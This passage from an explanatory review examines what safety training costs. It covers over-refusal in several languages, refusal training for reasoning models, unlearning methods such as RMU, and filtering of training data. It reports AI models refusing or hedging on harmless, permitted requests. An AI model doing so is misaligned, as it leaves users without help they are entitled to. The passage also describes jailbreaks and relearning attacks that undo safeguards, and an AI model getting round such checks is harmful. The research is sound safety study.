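GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less dangerous than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

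These are good results, but they are weaker evidence about harmless requests than the headline suggests. When a model graded responses to about 9,000 prompts on a four-point helpfulness scale, the paired comparison showed only a small gain on clearly harmless requests and a gain of more than a point on malicious ones. The scale partly guarantees the larger gain, since a bare refusal gets the lowest mark and general safety advice gets the next one up.

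The automatic grading also leaves unsafe answers out of the helpfulness average. If o3 gave a chemist a useful answer that the grader considered unsafe, GPT-5 lost nothing in the comparison by withholding that information. The human reviewers compared every pair and still preferred the safe completions. But both models in each pair had safety training, so the experiment shows that one method reduces helpfulness less than the other, without measuring how much the better method still reduces it.

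Other developers have moved in the same direction. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes a preference for more helpful answers that stay within policy. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes growing research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives, though its own method keeps the refusal and tries to make it more constructive.

### A higher cost outside English

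XSTest and OR-Bench are in English, as is much of developers' safety training data. In August 2026, Yoon and colleagues translated 100 prompts from XSTest and 200 from OR-Bench into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They gave the prompts to four open models and to altered versions that no longer refused. A judge model compared the answers, and the table shows how often it rated the altered version's answer more helpful, with partial credit for ties. A figure above 50% suggests that the safety behaviour makes answers less helpful.

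| Model | English | Average of five other languages | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 18% | 37% | +19 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 28% | 39% | +11 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 50% | 51% | +1 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 57% | 47% | −10 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety measures "consistently" reduce helpfulness more for people who use languages other than English. Their figures support this for two of the four models. Llama 3.3 shows almost no difference, and Qwen3 loses more helpfulness in English because its safety behaviour often failed to engage in other languages.

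For Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, the figures are below 50% in every language, so the judge usually preferred the normal model to the one without refusals. This is more likely because the alteration did some damage of its own than because safety made the models more helpful. The altered Gemma scored between 2.5 and 4.8 points lower than the original on ordinary tests in the six languages. An altered model may also keep other habits from safety training, so it differs from a model that never had that training. Yoon and colleagues accept that it is an imperfect stand-in. Its flaws make the absolute figures unreliable, but they distort the comparison between languages only if the damage was worse in some languages than in others.

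Several checks suggest that most of the gap is real. Among pairs of answers of similar length, it was still 13 points for Gemma and 8 for Qwen2.5, so a judge's preference for longer answers would not fully explain it. On ordinary requests that don't sound dangerous, the gap shrank to 6 points for Gemma and vanished for Qwen2.5, so it appears mostly on sensitive topics. The strongest support comes from the normal models' refusal counts, which require no stand-in. Gemma refused 22 of 100 prompts from the OR-Bench hard set in English and an average of 42 in the other five languages. For Qwen2.5 the figures were 12 and 23.

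Yoon and colleagues trained two small models, one with English safety examples and one without. English users were the worst affected by the safety examples. The judge preferred the answers from the model without them 57.9% of the time in English, compared with 41.6% in the four other languages they could test. This matches the pattern in Qwen3, which belongs to the same family as the small models. The experiment does not test the explanation for Gemma, whose safety behaviour worked about equally well in all the languages. Training a model on English safety data may therefore leave users of other languages with too little protection, and extending the protection to them may cause more needless refusals.

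### A lasting cost or an early fault?

Later models mostly stopped making the crude refusals seen in 2023. Claude 2.1 had refused 73% of OR-Bench's main set, and the largest Llama 2 model had refused 96% of its hard set. In English, the four models that Yoon and colleagues tested refused between 1% and 3% of a sample from the main set and between 10% and 22% of a sample from the hard set. Neither the small samples (100 prompts each) nor possible training on these public benchmarks or similar prompts easily explains so large a fall, and Claude and GPT improved in the same way. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, so closed models released in 2026 may do better still.

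Less visible side effects have lasted longer, including less detailed answers, which refusal counts don't capture. Users of some languages also get more refusals than English speakers, although results from Llama 3.3 suggest developers can nearly close the gap.

When a developer decides to withhold information, users with a legitimate need for it lose out, even if the model is better trained. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the engineering version of their pyrotechnics question, it declined to give the figures, pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. This is a much better refusal than "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", but a licensed pyrotechnician who needed the figures would still have been better off with o3. Developers also block some topics with separate classifiers, and users may not be able to tell which safeguard blocked their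 request.

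## Safety training of reasoning models

The refusal tests described so far mostly involved models that answer immediately. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which first writes out a long chain of reasoning in which it can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which anyone could download, in January 2025. Researchers soon began training open reasoning models to refuse harmful requests, and one such experiment lowered a model's reasoning accuracy by 31 points, about half its original level.

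### A habit that training can undo

Reasoning models have much the same structure as ordinary assistants. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* traces the difference between them to post-training. Some developers fine-tune an assistant on long worked solutions, often generated by a stronger model. Others use reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did for o1, often on problems with checkable answers.

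Both methods teach the model to keep working on a problem before it answers, and its scores on hard problems depend on this habit. If a developer then fine-tunes the model on 1,000 harmful questions, each followed by one line of reasoning and a refusal, every example makes brief reasoning more likely. The data includes no mathematics problems, so nothing in it teaches the model to be brief only when a question is harmful.

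### Direct refusals and reasoned refusals

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the damage in s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had made by training an ordinary Qwen assistant on worked solutions. They fine-tuned separate copies on two datasets, each with 1,000 harmful questions. In DirectRefusal, which they built themselves, the reasoning is always "I should not answer this question!" and a refusal follows. SafeChain has several paragraphs of reasoning about what the user might want and what harm could result. Each training run took 10 to 15 minutes on eight GPUs.

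The table gives accuracy on three reasoning tests and the share of 1,000 harmful test questions that received a harmful answer, according to a judge model. All figures are percentages.

| Version | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA (hard science) | MATH500 (mathematics) | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen assistant | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
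| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Safety training lowered the model's reasoning score by 30.9 points when it used direct refusals and by 7.1 points when it used reasoned ones. Ten minutes of training on direct refusals left the model worse at reasoning than the assistant it was built from. But reasoning training had raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%, so the safety training was partly restoring caution that the original assistant already had.

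The larger loss is far too big to be chance, but the smaller one is less certain. On AIME, the fall from 40% to 30% is three problems out of 30. On GPQA, the fall is 14 questions out of 198, which is less than a test of that size can reliably detect. Some loss is still likely, because scores fell on all three tests. SafeChain's developers had reported that their data improved reasoning on some tests.

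Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more reasoning models built from the same Qwen assistant, measuring reasoning only with GPQA. Training on direct refusals lowered each model's score by about 15 points. DeepSeek had trained one of the models on R1's reasoning, and SafeChain lowered that model's score by only one point (two questions). The researchers suggest the drop was small because SafeChain's reasoning came from a closely related DeepSeek model, so its style was similar to what the model had already learned. SafeChain also made this model only a little safer, reducing harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other model, LIMO, lost 8 points after SafeChain training and became no safer.

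The harm score covers some fairly mild requests. In one example, a user asked for the f-word in Spanish, and the judge flagged the correct answer as hateful and offensive. The model trained on DirectRefusal declined to answer. Huang and colleagues did not test harmless requests, so their figures don't measure any increase in over-refusal.

They concluded that a tradeoff between reasoning and safety seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety second. However, they tested only brief fine-tuning on harmful questions, with no ordinary problems mixed in and no reinforcement learning.

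### Reasoning about a written policy

OpenAI had already reported a much better result in *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which describes how the company trained o1 and its other early reasoning models to consult a safety policy before answering.

OpenAI trained a reasoning model to follow its written safety policy without having people write or label answers. It first trained the model to be helpful, using no safety data. It then gave the model prompts together with the relevant part of the policy, and the model generated reasoning that referred to the policy, followed by an answer. A reward model that was also given the policy filtered the results. OpenAI then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining examples, so that the model would learn to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, with the same reward model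 scoring the answers.

This differs from Constitutional AI, in which the principles shape the training data but the finished model never learns to reason from their text. In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to take payments for a porn site without the police tracing them. The model decodes the message, notes that the user is trying to trick it, works through the policy and refuses.

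OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and other leading models, and was also more willing to answer harmless questions from XSTest. But o1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than their safety training. OpenAI could have made a more direct comparison, because it first produced a reasoning model with no safety training. Its announcement does not compare that model's mathematics or programming scores with the finished model's, so the claim that safety training did little harm covers only over-refusal, not reasoning.

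It is also unclear how much the reasoning itself contributes. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open reasoning models with up to about 20 billion parameters. A simple predictor used a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether it would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. Switching the reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts. It made three of the models more compliant and the fourth more likely to refuse, and none improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. An early decision isn't always bad, because some requests are obvious. Still, the results suggest that o1's gains may come more from what OpenAI trained it on than from deliberation over each request.

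### When the examples come from another model

In deliberative alignment, OpenAI's model wrote its own training examples. Outside researchers who copy the method often take the reasoning from another model, and their results vary widely. *STAIR* (2025) reports that deliberative alignment made two open reasoning models much safer against plain harmful requests and lowered their GSM8K scores by less than one point each. GSM8K is easy for such models, which score around 90%, so a loss on harder problems might not show up.

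Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested many pairings of a "teacher" model that writes the reasoning and a "student" model that learns from it. A student with 14 billion parameters lost between 48% and 57% of its general performance when its teacher had 1.5 billion. The student apparently learned the weaker model's way of reasoning from the safety examples. Larger teachers preserved more of the student's ability but did not reliably make it safer.

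Student models also kept some of their old unsafe habits, and their unsafe answers were internally more similar to those of the original model. Pathmanathan and Huang used this similarity to choose the safest of eight answers, which reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average. They describe the loss in utility as minimal, but they report drops of 7.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% on MMLU. Generating eight answers to every request also takes about eight times as much computing, a tax of 700% by Leike's measure.

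### Three remedies from 2026

#### Rewriting the safety data

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether unfamiliar data causes the damage. Before training a model on a safety example, they had the model restate the reasoning and answer in its own words. They kept the original if the restatement was too long or turned into commentary on the task.

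s1.1-7B is a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' main model. Training it on the DirectRefusal safety dataset cut its average score on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%, but with a rewritten version of the dataset the average was 48.7%. Harmful answers fell from 55.1% to 1.2% with the original data and 1.9% with the rewritten data. Longer reasoning in the training data did not prevent the damage by itself, since a dataset with three-step reasoning about each request cut the average to 21.1%. Rewriting that dataset raised the average to 42.3%.

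A gentler form of fine-tuning trains a small set of added parameters at a lower learning rate. With the rewritten refusals, this method left the model's average reasoning score at 59.2%, slightly higher than before training, and reduced the share of harmful answers to 4.7%. With the original refusals, it also left reasoning intact, but only because the training had no effect, and the model was as unsafe as before.

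The absolute scores should be read with some caution, because Xie and colleagues stopped every answer at 5,000 tokens, which may lower the scores of a model that reasons at length. On MMLU-Pro, s1.1-7B scored only half as high as an ordinary Qwen assistant of the same size. They also reported over-refusal only for the original datasets. After training on DirectRefusal, the model answered 49.8% of XSTest's harmless questions, down from 100%. Ten examples were enough to lower that figure to 51.8%. A dataset that included harmless requests lowered it only to 81.2%.

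#### Steering updates away from general skills

Each step of training computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters. Sun and colleagues estimate which directions matter for general skills, using 100 to 200 ordinary examples of each skill, and remove them from the safety update:

update used = g − sum over skills of (g · u) u

Here g is the gradient from the safety examples, and each u is a skill's direction, scaled to length 1 and made perpendicular to the others. If a model had two parameters, a safety gradient of (3, 4) and a skill direction of (1, 0), the update would become (0, 4). The model still learns from the safety example, but only through changes that should not affect the skill. This holds only for small steps, so the method recalculates the directions every few steps.

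Sun and colleagues tested ordinary assistants, so their results only suggest what the method might do for reasoning models. Two rounds of ordinary safety training lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant's average score on six general tests by 5.1 points. With the projection, the loss was 1.9 points, and safety was similar. Their headline figure, an average gain of 42.7% with the projection and 34.0% without it, is less informative because it averages percentage changes across safety and general tests. Most of the improvement comes from one factual test, where the score was 3.03% with the projection and 0.53% without it.

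#### Rewarding safe reasoning

*SAVeR²* replaces most of the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. After a warm-up on 100 examples, the model receives separate rewards for assessing whether a request is harmful, keeping both its reasoning and its answer free of harmful content, making the two agree, and offering useful advice. GPT-4o assigns these rewards using a checklist written for each prompt, although the paper calls them "verifiable". Training also includes mathematics and programming problems, whose answers a program can check. When the safety update would lower the reward on these problems, the method removes the part of the update that conflicts with them.

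The researchers applied it to DeepSeek models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 671 billion parameters. The table compares the three remedies with ordinary safety training, which for *SAVeR²* means reinforcement learning with a single reward for safety.

| Remedy and model size (billions of parameters) | Before safety training | After ordinary safety training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 7 | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 |
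| Xie and colleagues, 32 | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 |
| Sun and colleagues, 7 | 56.9 | 51.8 | 55.0 |
| *SAVeR²*, 7 | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| *SAVeR²*, 14 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 73.8 |

The papers use different tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the DeepSeek models' scores by one to four points, so *SAVeR²* had little loss to recover. The loss was probably small because in reinforcement learning a model learns from answers it has written itself, so the examples always match its style.

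The largest model's score on MMLU fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, while the share of harmful prompts on which it reasoned safely rose from 38% to 73%. This is useful evidence because academics rarely study models this large, but MMLU mostly tests knowledge and might not reveal a loss in difficult mathematics.

*SAVeR²* claims to eliminate the safety tax, but its own tests of harmless requests contradict this. Before training, the model refused 4.7% of them on average. After training, it refused 47.7%, or 22.3% when the training data included harmless prompts that look dangerous.

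### Academic recipes and full pipelines

Academic experiments usually add a short safety stage to someone else's finished model, while large developers can work on safety throughout post-training, with far more data. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) compared the results of such work in 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, and ranked the models by how often attacks produced unsafe text.

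The three safest models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and one from Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, were all reasoning models. This shows that a developer can release a model that reasons at length and is comparatively safe. Ordinary models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning were among the most vulnerable. This training raised the success rate of one kind of attack against a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 7.9% to 58.6%. Academic studies of the alignment tax often start from models like these, whose reasoning training has already removed much of their safety.

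Li and colleagues credit reasoning for the top-ranked models' strong results, but their other findings make the developer's safety work a better explanation. The smaller GPT-OSS model was the safest even in its fast mode, which uses little reasoning, and Mistral's ordinary assistant was safer than its reasoning counterpart. On one test without added attacks, four models that can switch between modes produced unsafe text 16.3% of the time with long reasoning and 9.3% without it. With long reasoning, the final answers alone were unsafe 10.8% of the time, so much of the difference came from the reasoning text. Larger models were not consistently safer.

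The comparison covers only safety, so it can't show how much capability, if any, GPT-OSS lost to safety training. DeepSeek did address capability in its report on R1. According to Huang and colleagues, the report describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that improved helpfulness and harmlessness while also refining the model's reasoning. But security researchers soon reported that automated jailbreaks worked on R1 every time. The stage may have avoided harming the model's reasoning partly because it taught so little resistance to attack.

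### Safety itself, or how researchers added it?

Most of the 31-point loss probably came from the training data and the heavy fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues changed only the wording of the responses to the harmful questions, which recovered 30 of the 39 points that their smaller model had lost. Gentler training on the rewritten data avoided the loss altogether. Their experiment doesn't fully separate style from length, since a model that restates a one-line thought in its own words may also lengthen it.

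There is much less evidence that adding safety training last was the problem. OpenAI also trained o1 for helpfulness before safety, and none of these studies trained the same model in both orders. Mixing reasoning problems into the safety stage seems to help a little. Without them, the 7-billion-parameter *SAVeR²* model scored 90.6% on MATH500 instead of 93.1%.

Over-refusal has proved harder to remove than the loss in reasoning. Ri and colleagues found that existing safety training methods mostly made reasoning models refuse more requests of every kind. Even *SAVeR²*, which included harmless prompts in its training data, left its model refusing nearly five times as many harmless requests as before.

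## Removing dangerous knowledge after training

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge inside the model, where a well-designed prompt can still reach it. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself, so that a prompt that gets past the model's refusals can't retrieve it. In 2024, the Center for AI Safety and its collaborators published an unlearning method that lowered general knowledge scores by only one or two points. That figure is accurate, but most of the dangerous knowledge turned out to remain in the model.

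### How unlearning works

Researchers first studied unlearning in response to privacy laws, to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain records. Unlearning for safety aims to remove a model's knowledge of a whole subject, including facts that the developer never lists.

The developer needs two collections of text. The forget set covers the knowledge to remove, and the retain set covers what the model should keep. The simplest method trains the model to minimise this quantity:

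prediction error on the retain set − prediction error on the forget set

The model gets worse at predicting the forget set and stays good at predicting the retain set. But the error on the forget set can grow without limit, and the model's general ability may collapse as it does. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of unlearning methods, describes this as a risk of methods that change a model's weights. Other methods intervene while the model runs, for example by altering its input, without changing the weights. They preserve general ability but may leave the knowledge in place.

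Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, proposed a more controlled method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It works on activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each token at each layer. RMU minimises the sum of two terms:

average over forget-set tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α × average over retain-set tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the activation for token t at one chosen layer, and h₀(t) is the same activation in the original model. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, and it stays fixed throughout training. The number c sets how far the target lies along u. The double bars with the small 2 denote squared distance.

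The first term pulls the activations for all dangerous text towards one meaningless point. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, (1, 2), with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10. The target would be c × u = (6, 8), at a squared distance of 25 + 36 = 61. Training moves the activation towards this target, and later layers can't use the result. The second term penalises any change in the activations for harmless text. The weight α, which ranged from 350 to 1,600, sets the strength of this penalty.

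Li and colleagues used biology papers and passages about hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub as the forget set, and Wikipedia articles as the retain set. They had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing, but RMU worked better without them because text so similar to the forget set could reteach the model the unwanted knowledge.

### A small average loss

Li and colleagues also built a test of dangerous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Experts wrote questions about knowledge close to the most dangerous material, or a step towards it, so that publishing the test would not help an attacker. They withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. RMU lowered one model's score on the withheld questions by about as much as on the public ones, which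 suggests that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for the more sensitive ones.

The researchers applied RMU to biology and cybersecurity but not to chemistry, because they were unsure the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. The table gives scores before and after RMU, as percentages except for MT-Bench, which is scored from 1 to 10. Random guessing would score 25% on WMDP and MMLU.

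| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

The method lowered MMLU scores by 1 to 2 points and WMDP scores most of the way to chance. Three older unlearning methods lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by 7 to 17 points and removed less hazardous knowledge. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, had described an early version of the method as one that "removes hazardous knowledge, while retaining general model capabilities".

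However, most of MMLU's 57 subjects have nothing to do with viruses or hacking. Scores for the subjects closest to the forget set look very different.

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
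| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |

After unlearning, Zephyr and Yi scored no better than chance on introductory virology. If all 57 subjects counted equally, Yi's losses of 35 points in virology and 38 in computer security would together lower its average by only 1.3 points. Li and colleagues reported these losses and acknowledged that RMU "unlearns too much". They blamed the retain set, because its general Wikipedia articles give the method little information about which parts of virology to keep.

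How far the damage spreads seems to depend on the subject removed. Using RMU to remove international and professional law from Zephyr lowered its jurisprudence score from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing physics lowered its mathematics score much less, from 34.6% to 29.2%. Model size offered no obvious protection. Yi has nearly five times as many parameters as Zephyr, but its scores in virology and computer security both fell further, partly because they started higher.

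Much of this knowledge is dual-use, so Li and colleagues suggested giving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists and security professionals. This would protect the people whose losses don't show up in average scores, provided that the company can verify who they are.

### Was the knowledge gone?

Li and colleagues had some evidence that RMU removed the dangerous knowledge. They could not read the answers out of the model's activations with a simple predictor, and an automated attack on Yi failed with the two prompts they tried. But they noted that RMU changes only three layers and so might hide knowledge more than remove it. In one of their experiments, further training restored the cybersecurity knowledge. They intended RMU for models that a company keeps on its own servers, and said it would not protect a model whose weights anyone can download.

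Two studies later in 2024 tested much more rigorously whether unlearning hides knowledge rather than removing it. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined the public RMU version of Zephyr. They measured a drop in its WMDP biology score from 64.4% to 29.9% after unlearning. Their most effective recovery method brought the score back to 64.7% and left the model's general knowledge intact.

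They also trained Zephyr with a different unlearning method and, separately, with ordinary refusal training on the same subjects. These lowered its MMLU score by 6.0 and 8.4 points respectively, compared with 1.0 for RMU. All three protections eventually failed, but RMU, which lowered the score least, failed most readily in most of the tests. Łucki and colleagues questioned whether unlearning had any real advantage over refusal training.

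Deeb and Roger (2024) used a strict definition of removal in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* If the year the World Health Organization was founded has really been removed from a model, for example, the model's weights should give no clue whether it was 1948 or 1949. They then tried to recover unlearned facts that nobody could guess from the other information they used, so that any success would come from knowledge still in the weights.

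Researchers tested RMU and two other methods, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and focused on versions that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other subjects. For facts learned in pretraining, they recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy. Some of that accuracy comes from guessing. If a model first scored 60% on four-option questions, 88% of its accuracy would be 52.8%, which is about 79% of the way back from chance. Even so, most of the knowledge was still in the model and had only become harder to access.

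Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning looks more robust when researchers first teach a model made-up facts and then remove them. Several popular benchmarks work this way, so they may overstate how robust the methods they test are.

### Damage further from the target

The WMDP paper measured damage in a few school and college subjects. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how damage varies with distance from the forgotten text. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They then ran three unlearning methods other than RMU on a Llama model with about 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with about 7 billion.

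They mainly measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. They divided perplexity after unlearning by perplexity before it, so a ratio of 1 means no change. The next table shows the results for Llama with gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget set badly. The researchers also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages to check that higher perplexity meant lost knowledge.

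| Passages tested | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
| Other passages on the same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

The model lost about one point of accuracy on unrelated topics for every three it lost on the target, and it still answered most questions about the target correctly.

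Gradient ascent is the worst case, because it has no retain set. With the other two methods, perplexity rose by only 5% to 65% even on the forget set, though the damage followed the same order on average. RMU seems far more selective, since Zephyr lost 32.5 points on WMDP biology and one point on MMLU. But Su and colleagues cite Ko and colleagues (2025), who found that scores on standard benchmarks can stay high after substantial damage to other knowledge. An MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that distant knowledge survived.

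Some forget sets also did much more damage than others, even with the same model, method and settings. Su and colleagues could partly predict the damage from features such as the similarity between the forget set and the text they wanted to protect. For Llama with gradient ascent, their best predictor explained about 82% of the variation on topics that weren't used to train it. A developer could use such a forecast to reject a risky forget set before unlearning anything.

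### Copying the model into a fresh network

If unlearning leaves hidden knowledge in a model's weights, one remedy is to discard the weights and keep only the behaviour. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by training a student model to reproduce the predictions of the unlearned model, a method called distillation.

Their first experiment shows why the weights matter. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their predictions were almost identical. When they later trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They also trained a network with random initial weights to imitate the English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. Two models can behave alike and still differ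 greatly in how much hidden knowledge they hold.

The same thing worked when the teacher was an unlearned model. It suppressed the Korean, and the student learned from its behaviour without inheriting the hidden ability. Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing them by distillation:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

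The setting α ranges from 0, which leaves the unlearned model unchanged, to 1, which gives a nearly or wholly fresh network, and β sets the strength of the noise. More damage made the hidden knowledge harder to restore but took more computing to repair. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60% to 80% as much computing. The researchers also had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering would have meant checking all of it.

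These results come from models with about 100 million parameters and from tasks that are easy to separate, such as Korean and English or multiplication and addition. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues used Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. Distillation again made the knowledge harder to restore, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general performance. The researchers suspect they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original pretraining.

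Distillation on this scale takes far more computing than InstructGPT's reinforcement learning did. It requires another 60% to 80% of the computing already used to pretrain the model, which is a large addition even if no test score falls. The extra computing is small only when the developer was going to distil the model anyway, as many do to make a cheaper version, and could run the unlearning step first.

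### A more selective edit

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, tried to make unlearning last without retraining the whole model. When a model read a forget set on dangerous biology, the directions in which its activations varied most largely represented common English words and broad terms such as "virus" and "RNA", which the model also needs for harmless text. Existing unlearning methods concentrated their changes in these directions, and so did training that restored the knowledge. This would explain why unlearning both damages other abilities and is so easily undone.

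RepSelect weakens those directions in each update before applying it:

new update = a − sum over prominent directions of (1 − λ_min / λ) × (a · v) v

Here a is the original update, treated as a single vector for simplicity, and v is a prominent direction of length 1. λ measures how prominent that direction is, and λ_min is the value for the least prominent direction in the group. A direction ten times as prominent as the least prominent one keeps a tenth of its original share. This resembles the projection that Sun and colleagues used to protect general skills during safety training, except that it shrinks the shared directions instead of removing them.

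Sondej and colleagues tested three models, with 8 to 16 billion parameters, on five removal tasks. They stopped each method once it had changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by a small fixed amount. After an attempt to restore the knowledge, RepSelect had reduced the probability of the unwanted answers by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five other methods, including RMU. On WMDP biology, Llama gave the right answers an average probability of 1.7% after unlearning and at most 3.3% after further training. MMLU accuracy stayed within 1% to 2% of the original.

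This is the strongest evidence so far that an edit that takes little compute can also last, but the multiples make it look stronger than it is. RMU removed very little biology knowledge within the limit on disruption, so four times as much can still be a small reduction. For replies that condone animal abuse, the reduction that survived was around 13% per token, although this adds up over a long answer. The biology test had only 95 questions. A fall of 1% to 2% on MMLU can't rule out serious damage to neighbouring subjects, because Yi's average fell by only 2 points when RMU reduced its virology score to the level of guessing.

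### What a low tax buys

How much capability a model loses to RMU depends on what the method is supposed to achieve. RMU made models answer dangerous multiple-choice questions badly under normal use, with a loss of one or two points on MMLU and most of the model's virology performance. The early claim covered only this goal, but people had hoped unlearning would also keep models from easily regaining the knowledge. RMU never achieved that, so the capability loss it would require is unknown.

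Whether dangerous knowledge is removed or only hidden matters less for a model that stays on a company's servers. Users can't alter its weights, so hidden knowledge is harder to reach, and RMU might add some protection beyond refusal training. For a model that anyone can download, keeping the loss of other capabilities small is worth very little, because an attacker can undo the protection with little effort. Users who never try to undo it still lose the harmless knowledge suppressed along with the dangerous knowledge.

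It is not clear whether any leading developer uses unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge from a released model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites OpenAI, Google and Meta among the developers that filter their training data, and OpenAI and Anthropic among those that guard models with classifiers. It discusses unlearning as a research method and cites no developer that has released a model with it. This is only weak evidence that developers don't use unlearning, because the paper wasn't a survey of the industry and a company might not disclose the practice. The paper does give a reason they might avoid it. In experiments by Rathi, who works at Anthropic, and Radford, models trained on data that excluded the knowledge resisted later attempts to teach it to them about ten times as well as models treated with a leading unlearning method.

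Published research also shows little about how unlearning behaves in models as large as those companies sell. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) compared a new method with RMU on two models, with about 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger, Zephyr-7B, was the smallest of the three models on which Li and colleagues tested RMU in 2024.

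## Filtering toxic and explicit material out of training data

Unlearning mostly hides what a model knows, so developers have good reason to keep unwanted material out of the training data. OpenAI said it filtered DALL·E 2's training images because teaching the model new things later would be much easier than making it forget. The oldest such filters target insults, hate speech, violence and pornography, and filters for weapons knowledge came later. Hardly anyone would miss such material, and an early report found that models lost little without it. But the filters also removed a lot of harmless text and images, which disproportionately affected women and minority groups.

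### Word lists, classifiers and likelihoods

The simplest filter deletes every page that contains a word on a list. Google researchers used one to build C4, a collection of web text used to train many later models. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the list began as a way to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes "sex", so the filter removes health advice along with pornography. It also misses hateful pages that avoid the listed words.

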